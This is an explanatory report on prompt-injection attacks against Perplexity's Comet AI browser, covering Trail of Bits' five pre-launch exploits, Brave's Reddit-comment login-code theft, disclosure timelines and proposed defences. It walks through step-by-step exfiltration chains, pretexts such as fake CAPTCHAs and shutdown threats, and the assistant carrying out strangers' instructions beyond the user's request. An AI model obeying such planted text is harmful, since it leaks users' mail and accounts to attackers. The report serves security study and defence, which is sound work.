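# Prompt injection flaws disclosed in Perplexity's Comet browser, and Perplexity's responses

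## Comet, hidden instructions and how flaws are reported

Comet is a web browser made by Perplexity, a San Francisco company best known for its AI search engine. It is an AI browser, meaning that it has a built-in assistant that can read pages and take actions for the user. Users can ask the assistant in Comet's sidebar (the Comet assistant) to summarise an article, or to send an email or buy something through accounts they are already logged in to. From mid-2025 onwards, several teams of security researchers reported that strangers could also direct the assistant by putting instructions in a web page, link, document or image that it would then read. Perplexity responded with patches and a detector for planted text, but in some cases it said there was nothing to fix.

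### Launch and availability

Perplexity released Comet on 9 July 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month, after a June trial with some Windows users, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is available now for $200 per month* (2025). It also gave access to some people on a waiting list. On 2 October 2025 it dropped the fee and the waiting list, as PPC Land's *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost* reported. The earliest public disclosures therefore came while access to Comet was restricted, and the later ones came after anyone could download it.

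An Android version followed in November 2025, and Shrivastava (2026), in *Perplexity set to release Comet AI browser for iPhones on March 11*, reported that the iPhone version was planned for March 11. The iPhone version differs in one way that matters for security. Punto Informatico's *Perplexity Comet* explains that the iPhone assistant acts through a virtual browser in the cloud, and that the phone sends this browser the user's cookies (the small files by which a site recognises a logged-in visitor) if the user permits it. The assistant can then still use the user's logins, but from another machine.

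Comet was still available in late 2026. *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo* (Cubbins, 2026) reported a new iPhone release on 20 October. At the end of November, *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* (CNA) covered a privacy lawsuit by two Comet users. No court has yet tested their allegations. The features available for free have changed. *Comet*, an entry in the AI Agent Index hosted at MIT, placed the ability to act on pages in the $20 tier. *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason to abandon the browser* (Cubbins, 2026) reported that Perplexity moved browser control behind what it calls Computer credits in September 2026, which annoyed paying subscribers. Many of the attacks in the following sections need an assistant that can act as well as read, so the number of people exposed to them depends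 partly on pricing.

### What happens after a click on "Summarize"

Perplexity built Comet on Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is based on, and added a sidebar and three extensions of its own. The language model runs on Perplexity's servers. *Perplexity Comet*, a reverse-engineering report by the security research group Zenity Labs, describes how these parts work together.

The user types a request in the sidebar or clicks a button such as "Summarize", and the sidebar sends the request to the servers. Comet can supply the page to the model as plain text with light formatting, or as an outline taken from the accessibility tree, the description of a page that browsers maintain for screen readers. The model receives the request and the page text together as one input. If the task calls only for a summary, the model's answer streams back to the sidebar and no further steps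 follow.

If the model's output calls for an action, the servers send the sidebar a task message. The sidebar passes it to one of the extensions, which opens a second connection to the servers and carries out commands such as opening an address, clicking or typing text. The extension returns the result, often the content of a new page, and the model uses it to produce the next command. The commands run in the user's own browser, with the user's logins.

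Comet's assistant can reach some services, such as Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack and GitHub, more directly through authorised links called connectors.

Zenity Labs found checks in the extension's code that block its access to the browser's settings and password manager, files on the user's disk, sites on a list that Perplexity keeps, and sites the user has blocked. These checks are ordinary program code, so no wording on a web page can override them. They leave the rest of the web open to the extension, including the user's mail and bank.

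Comet's assistant has varied in how often it consults the user during a task. Reviewers at the AI Agent Index never saw it stop to ask for approval, although the user could halt it at any time. AiNews' *Perplexity upgrades Comet Assistant with smarter web actions, multi-tab control* described permission prompts in an upgrade four months after launch.

### Indirect prompt injection

Suppose a library's web page gives the Saturday opening time in black text and also contains, in white text on a white background, a request that whoever summarises the page recommend the café next door. A visitor sees only the opening time, but software that extracts a page's text usually keeps the words and drops their colour. The model therefore receives the user's request for a summary, the opening time, and a stranger's request to recommend the café, all as the same kind of text. A model trained to follow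 instructions may well recommend the café.

In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the assistant follows instructions planted in content it reads as if the user had given them. The planted text is called the injected instructions, and its location is the placement. *Agentic Browser Security*, a report by Chaikin and Sahib from the rival browser maker Brave, describes this weakness in Comet. The version they examined in July 2025 passed part of the page to the model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions.

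Comet's code is closed, but the code of *Browser Use*, an open-source browser agent, shows how such a design works internally. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) reports that *Browser Use* put the page's HTML at the very end of the model's input, with no boundary around it and no warning to the model about hostile text. Placing it there made matters worse because language models tend to give extra weight to the beginning and end of their input.

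A user who types a prompt to coax a chatbot into writing something its maker forbids is the attacker, and gains no access to anyone else's accounts. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and text on a web page is enough for the attacker to misuse the assistant's authority. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) points out that the attacker never touches the user's machine and needs no bug in the browser's code.

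Greshake and colleagues demonstrated several forms of hidden instruction before Comet existed, in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In one, an instruction in the middle of a Wikipedia article made a search assistant fetch a second instruction from elsewhere. In another, the instruction was hidden in an image.

The form in which the model receives a page determines whether a hidden sentence reaches it. White text survives in an accessibility tree but may be unreadable in a screenshot. An HTML comment, a note in the page's source that browsers never display, appears in neither. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *BrowseSafe++* that converting a page from one form to another can remove or alter an injection, which makes results from different assistants hard to compare.

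The same paper, by researchers at Perplexity and two universities, has the best evidence that such text occurs outside laboratories. The team collected pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, and kept those that a classifier or a set of text patterns had flagged as suspicious. Three language models then voted on whether each page contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. The vote identified such instructions on 58,036 of about 1.09 million distinct pages, or 5.3 per cent. Because all these pages had already been flagged, the figure does not measure how common such instructions are on the web as a whole. It also counts attempts whether or not they worked.

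Nobody claims to have fully solved prompt injection. Anthropic, a competing developer, presents a more resistant model in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* but still calls the problem far from solved. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that detection-based defences usually make an attack less likely to succeed without ruling out that type of attack, and that even a very small failure rate is too high for an assistant with access to email or banking. That standard is demanding, but an attacker can try again with little effort.

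### Why the same-origin policy does not help

Browsers' main protection against hostile pages is the same-origin policy, which stops one site's scripts from reading another site's data. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. A script on a shop's page may read that page and request more from the shop, but the browser won't let it read the visitor's inbox at a mail provider, even if the visitor is logged in there in another tab. The mail provider can choose to allow exceptions through cross-origin resource sharing.

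The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but a user is free to read an email in one tab and paste it into a forum in another, and the assistant acts from the user's position. Following injected instructions, it can open the mail provider's site, where the user's cookies log it in, and read the inbox. The inbox text is then part of the model's input, and the assistant can type it into any other site on the next command. The policy doesn't block this because no script reads across origins at any step. Chaikin and Sahib call the policy and its companion mechanism "effectively useless" here.

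According to Zenity Labs, websites cannot distinguish the assistant's clicks and keystrokes from a person's. *Perplexity Comet*, United Nations University's guide for its staff, says that an auditor reading an employer's logs would therefore attribute the assistant's actions to the employee.

### What a data theft needs

To steal data through the assistant, an attacker needs a placement the assistant will read, private data within its reach, and a way out.

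Attackers can put instructions in many places on a page, of which Chen and colleagues distinguish eighteen. On their own sites, attackers can hide any text they like. On other people's sites, they can use anything visitors are allowed to write, such as comments and posts, so a user who visits only reputable sites is not safe. Asking for a summary is enough to make the assistant read the text.

The private data is whatever the user's logins and connectors give access to, plus what the browser itself stores. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes a security test that Perplexity commissioned before launch. It lists page content and browsing history among the data the assistant can read, and identifies the tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history as ways data can leave a logged-in session.

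Exfiltration means moving private data to a place the attacker can read. The assistant might do this by sending an email, filling in a form or, as in Brave's first finding, posting a public reply. A much less conspicuous method is to open a web address that has the data written into it, since the server at that address receives the text as soon as the browser requests the page. An assistant allowed only to open pages can therefore still leak data.

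An attack fails if any one of these is missing, and much of the practical advice involves removing one. United Nations University tells staff to close every tab with the organisation's data or logins before they use Comet's AI features. This puts the private data out of reach, but it also gives up a good part of what the product is for. Other kinds of harm don't require all of these conditions. For example, an assistant can buy goods or delete files on a stranger's instructions without sending any data out.

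### How researchers report flaws

Most of the findings about Comet became public through coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately to the maker and publish it after an interval. The report usually includes a proof of concept, a demonstration that the attack works, which the researchers run under their own control and typically on their own accounts. The interval gives the maker time to repair the flaw before criminals read about it, and the prospect of publication gives the maker a reason to hurry. The length of the interval varies considerably. Brave published 26 days after its first report. Zenity Labs reported an attack on users' local files on 22 October 2025. Perplexity rated it critical and blocked the assistant's access to such files in code. The researchers confirmed that the block worked on 13 February 2026, sixteen weeks after the report.

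Many companies also run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of security flaws, and the AI Agent Index records that Perplexity has such a programme. Staff or contractors check each report against the programme's rules on what qualifies, try to reproduce the flaw and rate its severity. They can also close the report as "not applicable", meaning it describes no qualifying security problem. The reason may be that the attack does not work, that the damage looks too slight or that the reviewer misread the report, but the verdict alone does not show which.

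Prompt injection fits this system badly. A conventional flaw is in specific lines of code and behaves the same way each time, so a reviewer can reproduce it and an outsider can check the fix. A language model may follow injected instructions on one attempt and ignore them on the next. Perplexity can also change the model on its servers without releasing a new version of the browser, and the extensions update themselves from those servers too. When researchers write that Perplexity has fixed an injection flaw, they usually mean that their own demonstration failed when they repeated it. A differently worded attempt might still succeed. Brave's researchers tested Comet on 13 August 2025 and concluded that the flaw they had reported was patched, but later added a note to their published report saying that the fix was incomplete.

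## The audit before launch, April 2025

Perplexity knew of this weakness before it released Comet. In April 2025, three months before the launch, the security firm Trail of Bits tested the browser's AI features at Perplexity's request and built five proofs of concept. Each one sent emails from the user's Gmail account to an attacker's server when the user merely asked for a summary of a hostile page. Trail of Bits published its account on 20 February 2026, long after Chaikin and Sahib had reported a similar flaw in the released browser.

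### The threat model

A threat model shows where data and commands pass between parts of a system and what an attacker could do at each crossing. Trail of Bits builds threat models with a method it calls TRAIL (Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle). According to Trail of Bits (2025), the team lists the system's components and marks a trust boundary wherever a security control governs, or should govern, a connection between two of them. Components that share the same boundaries form a trust zone. The team then works out who could abuse the connections that cross a boundary, and how. The purpose is to find design flaws, so that the client doesn't have to fix the same mistake each time someone reports a new instance of it.

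Comet's map had two primary zones, the user's machine, which holds the browser profile, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which host the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools all have a legitimate purpose, and they all move data between the two zones. Page text goes to the servers, and commands come back. An attacker who can add to the text sent to the servers may therefore be able to direct the commands that come back.

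The published map has no boundary between the hostile site and Gmail, which both reach the assistant through the user's browser. All five exploits depend on the distinction between the two. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers several AI browsers without naming them, uses a finer map that treats every website as a separate zone. On that map, each of the three things a data theft needs involves a crossing between zones.

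### Four techniques

The testers found four ways to get the Comet assistant to follow injected instructions.

Summarization instructions exploit the user's request for a summary. The hostile page contains what look like directions for summarizing it, and the assistant often followed them. A fake security mechanism presents the attacker's demand as a protective measure, such as a validator or a CAPTCHA (a test websites use to keep out automated visitors). Fake system instructions imitate the format of a developer's standing instructions to a model, with labels marking where they begin and end. A fake user request imitates the format of a message from the user.

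Forged system and user messages work because the model receives the user's request and the page as one text, so anyone who can write on the page can also write the label that says who sent a message. Summarization instructions and fake security checks don't need a forged sender. Ordinary pages often give readers directions, and ordinary sites make visitors pass checks, so an assistant that ignored all of them would be of little use.

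These pretexts also occur outside security tests. Chen and colleagues saw fake policy updates and fake verification requests so often on live websites that they added both to their list of attack types.

Trail of Bits found several of the techniques particularly effective in combination, and three of the five exploits used two at once.

| Exploit | Techniques | Pretext for sending the text |
|---|---|---|
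| Fake CAPTCHA | Fake security mechanism | The site must check visitors for abuse |
| "Fragments" | Summarization instructions | The article is in several parts |
| "Fragments" with a threat | Summarization instructions, fake system instructions | As above, and the assistant faces shutdown if it fails |
| Security validator | Fake security mechanism, fake system instructions | A new policy requires a safety scan before any summary |
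| User impersonation | Fake user request, summarization instructions | The user meant a different page and has approved the sharing of data |

### The five exploits

The "fragments" exploit is the simplest to follow, and it contains the mechanism that most of the others reuse.

1. A user who is logged in to Gmail opens the attacker's page and asks the assistant to summarise it.
2. The page includes directions for the summary. According to these, the content is in three numbered fragments at separate addresses on the same site, and the assistant must fetch all three.
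3. The assistant opens the address of the first fragment. The attacker's server answers with a redirect, a standard reply that sends the browser on to a different address, in this case Gmail. The browser follows it and presents the user's cookies, so Gmail returns the user's mail.
4. The assistant takes the mail for the first fragment and fetches the other two.
5. The directions call for one more step, which is to combine the fragments by opening a further address with the text of each fragment written into it. The assistant encodes the text so that it can form part of a web address, and opens the result.
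6. The attacker's server receives the request and extracts the emails from the address.

The redirect hid the attack's target. In the part of the injected instructions that Trail of Bits published, every address belongs to the attacker's site, and the text never mentions Gmail or email. A filter that searched for commands to open someone's mail would have found nothing there. To stop the attack, the assistant would have had to recognize that the supposed first part of an article was actually an inbox, and then not send its contents anywhere. Sending them also looked ordinary, since the assistant only had to open one more page.

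In the fake CAPTCHA exploit, the hostile page had a fake abuse prevention system that required the assistant to visit an "abuse detection page", copy all the text there and submit it for verification. The detection page redirected to Gmail. The testers assured the assistant that the site would discard the data immediately, that various laws prevented it from storing any, and that the procedure was standard in the industry. They also threatened a 24-hour lockout for failing to comply. Fraudsters use similar reassurances and threats on people. The security firm Guardio later tried a fake CAPTCHA on the released browser.

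The security validator exploit began with a fake policy update requiring the assistant to have pages validated before summarising them. The assistant encoded the text of the current page and of a "notice" page, which redirected to Gmail, and sent both to the validator, which was the attacker's server. The server collected the emails and replied that the content was safe, with 98 per cent confidence. That reply gives the assistant reason to continue with the summary, so the user may never notice the theft.

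The user impersonation attack used two web pages. The first contained a message in the user's name, saying that the user had asked for a summary of the wrong page and wanted the assistant to follow the summarising steps on another. The message also authorised the assistant to share sensitive and personal information with the attacker's site. The assistant followed the steps on the second page, which led it to collect the contents of emails from Gmail and submit them to an address the attacker controlled. Trail of Bits compares this to privilege escalation, in which an intruder uses limited access to gain more. Unlike a conventional system, which stores permissions where an intruder cannot simply change them, the assistant accepted a permission written on a web page.

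In all five exploits, the attacker controls the page and has to lure a Comet user to it. To exploit the flaw that Brave reported after the launch, an attacker needed only to post a comment on somebody else's site.

### The misspelt warning

The threatening version of the "fragments" exploit opened with a false system warning that the assistant was performing badly and might be shut down, so it had to succeed at this task to go on existing. The testers' first draft, which contained three accidental spelling mistakes, worked. When they corrected the mistakes, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and did not act on it.

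Most people would be more suspicious of the misspelt version, since bad spelling is a familiar sign of a scam. Trail of Bits did not explain the result. One guess is that the model had learned from correctly spelt examples of the same trick, and the mistakes made this one look different enough to pass. Trail of Bits also did not report how many times it ran each version, and a few runs could produce this contrast by chance.

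The result still counts against any defence that depends on the model detecting fraud. The assistant detected it in one wording but not in the other, although the demand, the threat and the potential damage were the same. An attacker can try variants until one works, without understanding why it does. The plain "fragments" exploit contained no warning and still worked, which suggests that the correctly spelt warning gave the assistant a reason to suspect fraud.

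Detecting an attack doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it, either. Chen and colleagues tested fifteen models on pages with injected instructions, asking each model in one test whether the page contained an attack and giving it an ordinary task on the same page in another. When a model followed the injected instructions, it had flagged the page in the other test 74 per cent of the time. The share is high partly because many of these models flag most attacked pages. The models differed a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the instructions on about 20 per cent of pages, against 2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These models are much newer than any Comet could have used in April 2025, so the problem has outlasted the version that Trail of Bits tested.

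*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules in the system around it. The paper supports making models more resistant but argues that this is not enough on its own. In the "fragments" case, such a rule might be ordinary code that refuses to open Gmail while the assistant is summarising another site, regardless of spelling.

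### The recommendations

Based on the audit, Trail of Bits made five recommendations for any company that builds AI into its products. It advised them to model AI-specific threats before deployment; keep system instructions, user input and outside content at separate levels of trust; test regularly against a library of injection techniques; give the assistant only the permissions it needs for its core function; and validate, clean and monitor what the assistant reads, as they would any other untrusted input.

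Of these measures, limiting permissions looks the most dependable. If the assistant cannot open the user's mail while summarising a page, all five exploits fail, however persuasive the page is. Regular testing catches known attacks and some variants, but the misspelt warning shows how little an attacker may need to change. Separate levels of trust would address the cause, although Trail of Bits doesn't explain in the audit post how to enforce them in a language model.

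The firm's article on unnamed AI browsers makes more specific proposals, such as running the assistant's tools in a separate browser instance that has none of the user's cookies. The redirect to Gmail would then have led to a login page. Trail of Bits acknowledges that the assistant could no longer work in accounts where the user is already logged in, which takes away much of the convenience of an AI browser.

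Another proposal extends the same-origin policy to the assistant. The browser would keep a list of every site whose content had entered the conversation. With one site on the list, the assistant could send requests only to that site, and with two or more it could send none. In the "fragments" exploit, only the attacker's site would have been on the list when the redirect pointed to Gmail, so the browser should have refused to follow it. If the redirect had gone through anyway, Gmail would have joined the list and the browser would have blocked the final request, which had the emails in its address. Something like this seems necessary if the assistant is to keep the user's logins. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a study of seven AI browsers, found that in the least restrictive cases a hostile site with a successful injection could use the assistant to steal content from other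 sites. But the rule would also block tasks people want an AI browser to do, such as copying a flight time from an email into a hotel's booking form.

### What Perplexity fixed

In a statement for the audit post, Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, wrote that the firm's approach had helped Perplexity "identify and close these gaps before launch" and that its threat modelling now informs the company's continuing security tests.

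Readers cannot check the first part from the post. Trail of Bits does not report how often any of the exploits succeeded, which fixes Perplexity made, or whether anyone ran the exploits again after the fixes. It also does not rate the findings. Under the firm's own method, a comprehensive threat model assesses how severe each finding is and how hard it would be to exploit, then recommends an immediate stopgap and a longer-term remedy. Trail of Bits has published such reports for open-source projects, including Linkerd and curl, but the Comet post has only the general recommendations.

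For Perplexity's response to the findings, Trail of Bits refers readers to a Perplexity blog post and a research paper on prompt injection in AI browser agents. The description fits BrowseSafe, the work on detecting injections that Perplexity and Purdue University released in November 2025, with Polley among the authors. BrowseSafe appeared four months after the launch, so it is poor evidence of what Perplexity had fixed beforehand.

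Polley's statement may well be accurate if "these gaps" means the five exploits as Trail of Bits wrote them, but it is harder to accept if it means the underlying weakness. Chaikin and Sahib reported that in July 2025, the month Comet was released, the browser still did not separate page text from the user's instructions. Trail of Bits recommends this separation, but it published its list for the whole industry and does not say whether Perplexity received the same advice in April.

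## The Reddit comment that obtained a login code, July and August 2025

Brave found the flaw while developing a competing product, a version of its browser assistant Leo that could open sites and complete purchases for the user. For comparison, it examined existing tools, including Comet and a browser agent called Nanobrowser. On 25 July 2025, sixteen days after Comet's launch, Brave told Perplexity that text on a web page could take control of the Comet assistant. Artem Chaikin, a mobile security engineer, did the research and wrote it up with Shivan Kaul Sahib, Brave's vice president for privacy and security. Their demonstration used a single Reddit comment to obtain a login code for the reader's Perplexity account.

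### From the comment to the code

The victim in Chaikin and Sahib's proof of concept uses Comet while logged in to Perplexity and Gmail. For the last step, the victim must also be logged in to Reddit.

1. The attacker comments on a Reddit post and puts the injected instructions behind a spoiler tag. Reddit covers text marked in this way until a reader clicks on it, but the words are still part of the page.
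2. The user opens the post and clicks the button that summarises the current page. Comet sends the model part of the page, including the covered comment.
3. The assistant follows the instructions and opens the user's account page on Perplexity's site, where it reads the user's email address.
4. It opens a Perplexity login page at an address with an extra full stop after ".ai" and enters the email address. Perplexity emails the user a one-time code.
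5. It opens Gmail and reads the code.
6. It replies to the attacker's comment on Reddit, and the reply contains the email address and the code.

The user does nothing after clicking the button.

Any reader could have revealed the text behind the spoiler tag with one click, and it was addressed to Comet. It told Comet what to do without offering a pretext, unlike the exploits that Trail of Bits had built in April, which used pretexts such as a security check. Comet still followed the instructions, which suggests that its model had little resistance to injected instructions in July. The spoiler tag may not have been necessary, since people often ask for a summary of a long thread to avoid reading it.

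Stealing the code through a Reddit reply is conspicuous, because the reply is public and appears under the victim's name. Anyone else reading the thread could also use the code first. But the attacker needs only a Reddit account, not a server or a website. A filter that blocked traffic to suspicious sites would not have helped, because the assistant visited only Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail.

Chaikin and Sahib also mention banking sites and saved passwords as possible targets, but their demonstration involved neither. The risk to bank accounts follows fairly directly from the demonstration, since the assistant could open any site where the user was logged in. The risk to saved passwords is more doubtful because Zenity Labs found code in Comet's extension that blocks access to the browser's password manager, although that code may not have been there in July.

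### The extra full stop

The attacker needed Perplexity to send a new login code, which it does when someone tries to log in. The user was already logged in, so Perplexity's site would not normally show a login form. The extra full stop in the address made the form appear.

In the internet's naming system, a full stop at the end of a domain name marks the name as complete. The forms with and without it normally lead to the same server, but browsers treat them as different sites. The URL Standard, published by the browser standards group WHATWG, describes two such domains as "not equivalent and typically treated as distinct". This behaviour dates back to at least 2014. After another browser developer pointed out that Chrome kept separate storage for the two forms, Smith (2014) noted that Firefox's engine treated them as separate origins. Van Kesteren (2022) also described them as normally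 distinct origins in the standard's issue tracker.

A browser stores login cookies separately for each site. Since Comet is built on Chromium, it would have had no Perplexity cookies for the address with the full stop, and the user would have appeared logged out to Perplexity's server. The server therefore returned a login page.

Browsers usually warn users when a site's security certificate does not match its address. That warning was unlikely here because, according to Smith, Chrome and Firefox ignore the final full stop when they compare the two. The assistant could reach the login page over an ordinary encrypted connection.

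Perplexity could probably have blocked this route with a small change to its web server that redirected visitors from the address with the full stop to the usual one. The assistant would then have found the user already logged in. It might have been able to log the user out and start again, but only with further instructions. A redirect would not have fixed the main weakness, though. The assistant would still have obeyed strangers' comments, and another comment could have sent it somewhere else. Chaikin and Sahib do not say what Perplexity changed in response to their report, so it is unclear whether the company repaired the login page, the model or the way Comet passed page text to the model.

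### Why the code was enough

Perplexity lets people log in with an email address and a one-time code instead of a password. The code is supposed to prove that the person logging in can read mail sent to that address. In Brave's attack, the assistant read the code in the user's mail and passed it on, so the attacker could log in without access to the mailbox.

According to Chaikin and Sahib, the email address and the code together are enough to take over the account. The attacker has to use the code before it expires, so a person or script must be watching the thread. The attack also works only if Perplexity accepts the code from a different machine than the one that requested it. If Perplexity had tied each code to the browser session that requested it, the attacker could not have used the code in the Reddit reply.

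An attacker who has logged in to the account can keep using it from elsewhere without the assistant. Injected instructions alone give the attacker control of the assistant only while the user has Comet open and the task is running.

The same sequence could in principle work against accounts other than the Perplexity one. The assistant had to open the user's inbox to find the code, and many other services also email login codes and password-reset links. The attack would work if the assistant could find the right login page and the service required nothing beyond access to the mailbox.

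### Where one control would have stopped it

Chaikin and Sahib proposed four measures that could have prevented attacks like this. Each would have interrupted the Reddit attack at a different point or in a different way.

| Measure | First step it could have stopped | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the user's instructions from page text | Treating the comment as a request | The model respects the separation |
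| Check proposed actions against the user's request | Opening the account page | The checker judges correctly and resists manipulation |
| Require confirmation for sensitive actions | Requesting the login code, or at the latest posting the reply | The browser recognises the action as sensitive and the user reads the prompt |
| Isolate agentic browsing from regular browsing | Opening the account page | Ordinary summaries cannot trigger the assistant's browsing tools |

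Separating the user's words from the page's text acts earliest but is the least reliable defence. The browser can label which words the user typed and which came from Reddit when it sends them to Perplexity's servers, but the labels don't guarantee that the model will treat the page text only as material to summarise. Chaikin and Sahib acknowledge this in their post, writing that a model's output must be treated as potentially unsafe once it has received both kinds of text. The labels are still useful because a program must be able to identify the user's request before it can compare an action with it.

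The Reddit attack is an easy case for the action check. The user wanted a summary of a page that was already open, which had nothing to do with opening account settings, requesting a login code, reading email or posting a public reply. Even a crude check should have flagged the first of these actions. The "fragments" exploit from the April audit would have been harder to catch, because it began by fetching what appeared to be further parts of the same article. Attacks are also harder to catch when the user's request is broad. If someone asks the assistant to deal with their unread messages, opening Gmail and sending replies are both reasonable actions.

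Asking the user for confirmation could have worked at two points. Asking before the login request would have stopped Perplexity from sending the code. Asking before the reply would have let the assistant read the inbox, but stopped it from posting anything it found there. Chaikin and Sahib give the example of a browser that always asks right before it sends an email, and a public post seems to belong in the same category.

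A rule that covers only sending and posting leaves a gap, because opening a web address can also carry data to an attacker, as it did in the April exploits. One participant in the Hacker News thread *Comet AI browser can get prompt injected from any site* noted that loading an image from an attacker's server leaks data as easily as sending an email does. But a browser that asked for permission before loading every image or page would be too tedious to use, and users would soon approve the prompts without reading them.

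Isolation looks like the strongest of the four against this attack. Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser must be able to open the user's email and send messages when the user only wants a summary of a Reddit discussion. It doesn't need to, because the model needs only the text of the page and a place to write the answer. Comet, however, could turn a request for a summary into a browsing task whenever the model's output called for an action. If the summarise button had started a mode without browsing tools, the hidden comment could have distorted the summary but could not have made Comet open the account page. Ordinary program code can enforce that restriction.

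Even then, some data could leak. The same Hacker News participant pointed out that a summary might include an image whose address the attacker had chosen, and the model could write text from the page into that address. The participant compared the remaining danger to cross-site scripting, a conventional flaw in which an attacker's code runs inside one website with the visitor's login. The flaw would still be worth fixing but would be much less serious, because an attacker who might learn what the user's Reddit page contains could no longer reach Gmail or Perplexity.

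### The incomplete fixes

Brave published the following timeline with its findings.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave discovers the flaw and reports it to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and makes a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave tests again, finds the fix incomplete and sends Perplexity more details |
| 11 August | Brave gives one week's notice of publication |
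| 13 August | Brave's final test indicates that Perplexity has patched the flaw |
| 20 August | Brave publishes the details |
| After publication | Brave finds that Perplexity still has not fully mitigated this kind of attack, reports it again and adds a note to its post |

Perplexity responded quickly at first, with a change in place two days after the report. The timeline has no entry between the failed retest on 28 July and the notice on 11 August, so Perplexity may have finished the second round of repairs soon after the retest or only after Brave set a deadline.

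The note about the incomplete fix is undated, but Simon Willison, a software developer who writes regularly about prompt injection, mentioned it on his weblog on 25 August, so Brave must have added it within five days of publication. Brave does not describe the attack that succeeded. It refers to "the kind of attack described here", which suggests a variation on the Reddit demonstration, but the original may also have started working again. In either case, the attack's failure on 13 August was weak evidence of a lasting fix.

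Coordinated disclosure of flaws like this one can also help attackers if the fix is incomplete. Brave waited until its test attack no longer worked and then published the steps, as researchers normally would. Similar attacks turned out to still work, so for a time attackers had a public description of a method that Perplexity had not fully blocked. Perplexity was still restricting access to Comet, which limited the number of people exposed at first.

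News reports differed on whether the flaw was fixed. Thurrott's *Brave Discovers Security Vulnerability in Perplexity Comet* described the issue as fixed and dated a more complete repair to 28 July, although Brave's timeline lists a failed retest that day. The Decoder's *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity’s Comet browser* reported that Perplexity had issued updates but that, according to Brave, the problem remained.

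### Perplexity's reply and the search for a final fix

PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying, "This vulnerability is fixed." The spokesperson added that Perplexity had a robust bounty programme and had worked directly with Brave to identify and repair the flaw. Perplexity also told CNET that it had patched the flaw, according to Digital Watch's *Brave uncovers vulnerability in Perplexity’s Comet that risked sensitive user data*.

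Brave's account supports part of this. The two companies exchanged information about the repair, and Brave concluded on 13 August that the patch seemed to work. But Brave's timeline lists only Brave as finding the flaw, and it ends with Brave reporting the problem again.

The two companies may also have meant different things by a fix. Perplexity's spokesperson referred to "this vulnerability", which could mean only the Reddit demonstration as Brave first reported it, whereas Brave's note is about a kind of attack. Brave's broader meaning matters more to users, because a criminal has no reason to copy the demonstration exactly.

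Perplexity's security team was later more cautious than its spokesperson had been. PPC Land quotes a company blog post of 22 October that calls malicious prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry". Perplexity could still have fixed one particular flaw, but this description makes a permanent fix for the whole type of attack implausible.

Neither company appears to have published a later test confirming that Perplexity fully fixed the August flaw. The day before Perplexity's blog post, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* described another way to inject instructions into Comet and called the problem systemic. It did not say whether the August attack still worked.

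The closest thing to confirmation of a repair is a post on Sahib's personal website, *comet privacy*, which says that "until recently" a request to summarise a Reddit post could lead to a complete account takeover. This implies that the attack no longer worked when he wrote the post, which was after OpenAI announced its Atlas browser on 21 October 2025. Sahib had no interest in flattering Perplexity, which makes the post useful evidence, but he gives no date for the repair and describes no test. He also says that injecting instructions into Comet remains "essentially trivial". His June 2026 update to the post concerns a separate complaint, that Comet sends the addresses of visited pages to Perplexity.

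### Brave as a competitor

Brave had a commercial interest in these findings. It makes a rival browser and was building a rival assistant, and its post about Comet also promoted its reputation for privacy. The companies also had a dispute over credit for Brave's open-source ad-blocking engine, which Comet uses. Sahib says Perplexity gave the credit the licence requires only after several exchanges with Perplexity's lawyers.

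This interest is a reason to be careful with Brave's more general judgements about Comet, but it does little to weaken this finding. Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and changed its product in response. Trail of Bits, which Perplexity was paying, had found the same weakness three months earlier. Brave also later reported flaws in other AI browsers, including Fellou and Opera Neon. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a later page on his website, Sahib presents those disclosures as proof that Comet was not an isolated case of bad practice.

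### Willison's objection

Willison agreed with Brave that Comet's flaws were severe, but he doubted that Brave could do better. He objected in particular to Brave's advice to separate the user's instructions from the website's content before sending them to the model. He said that in nearly three years of discussion, nobody had demonstrated a convincing way to make a model tell the two apart once it receives them as one text. He expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed" and warned Brave about criticizing others for flaws its own product might share.

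Brave has since changed the wording of its advice. Willison quoted a version in which the browser separates the user's request from the page's text when it sends them "to the model", but the post now says "to the backend", meaning the company's servers. A server can keep the two apart and use the request to check what the model proposes, whereas making the model itself keep them apart is the unsolved problem Willison had described. The change addresses his criticism of the wording, but it does not make the model's output trustworthy.

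Replying to similar criticism on Hacker News, Sahib wrote that Brave had never claimed the proposed checks would be enough. He called them "necessary, not sufficient" because they were easy steps that browser makers should take anyway and would have stopped this simple attack. He argued that a measure that catches 90 per cent of easy attacks is worth having as long as there are other measures in place. He considered isolation the most important measure, and said the hard part was isolating the assistant while keeping it useful.

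Several participants rejected this reasoning. One argued that ordinary probabilities do not apply to input chosen by an attacker. A lock that fails on one random attempt in a million may be adequate, but an attacker who finds wording that gets past a model can use it against many people. Using a second model to check the first might make such wording harder to find, but not impossible. Another participant concluded that the only safe choice was not to build the product.

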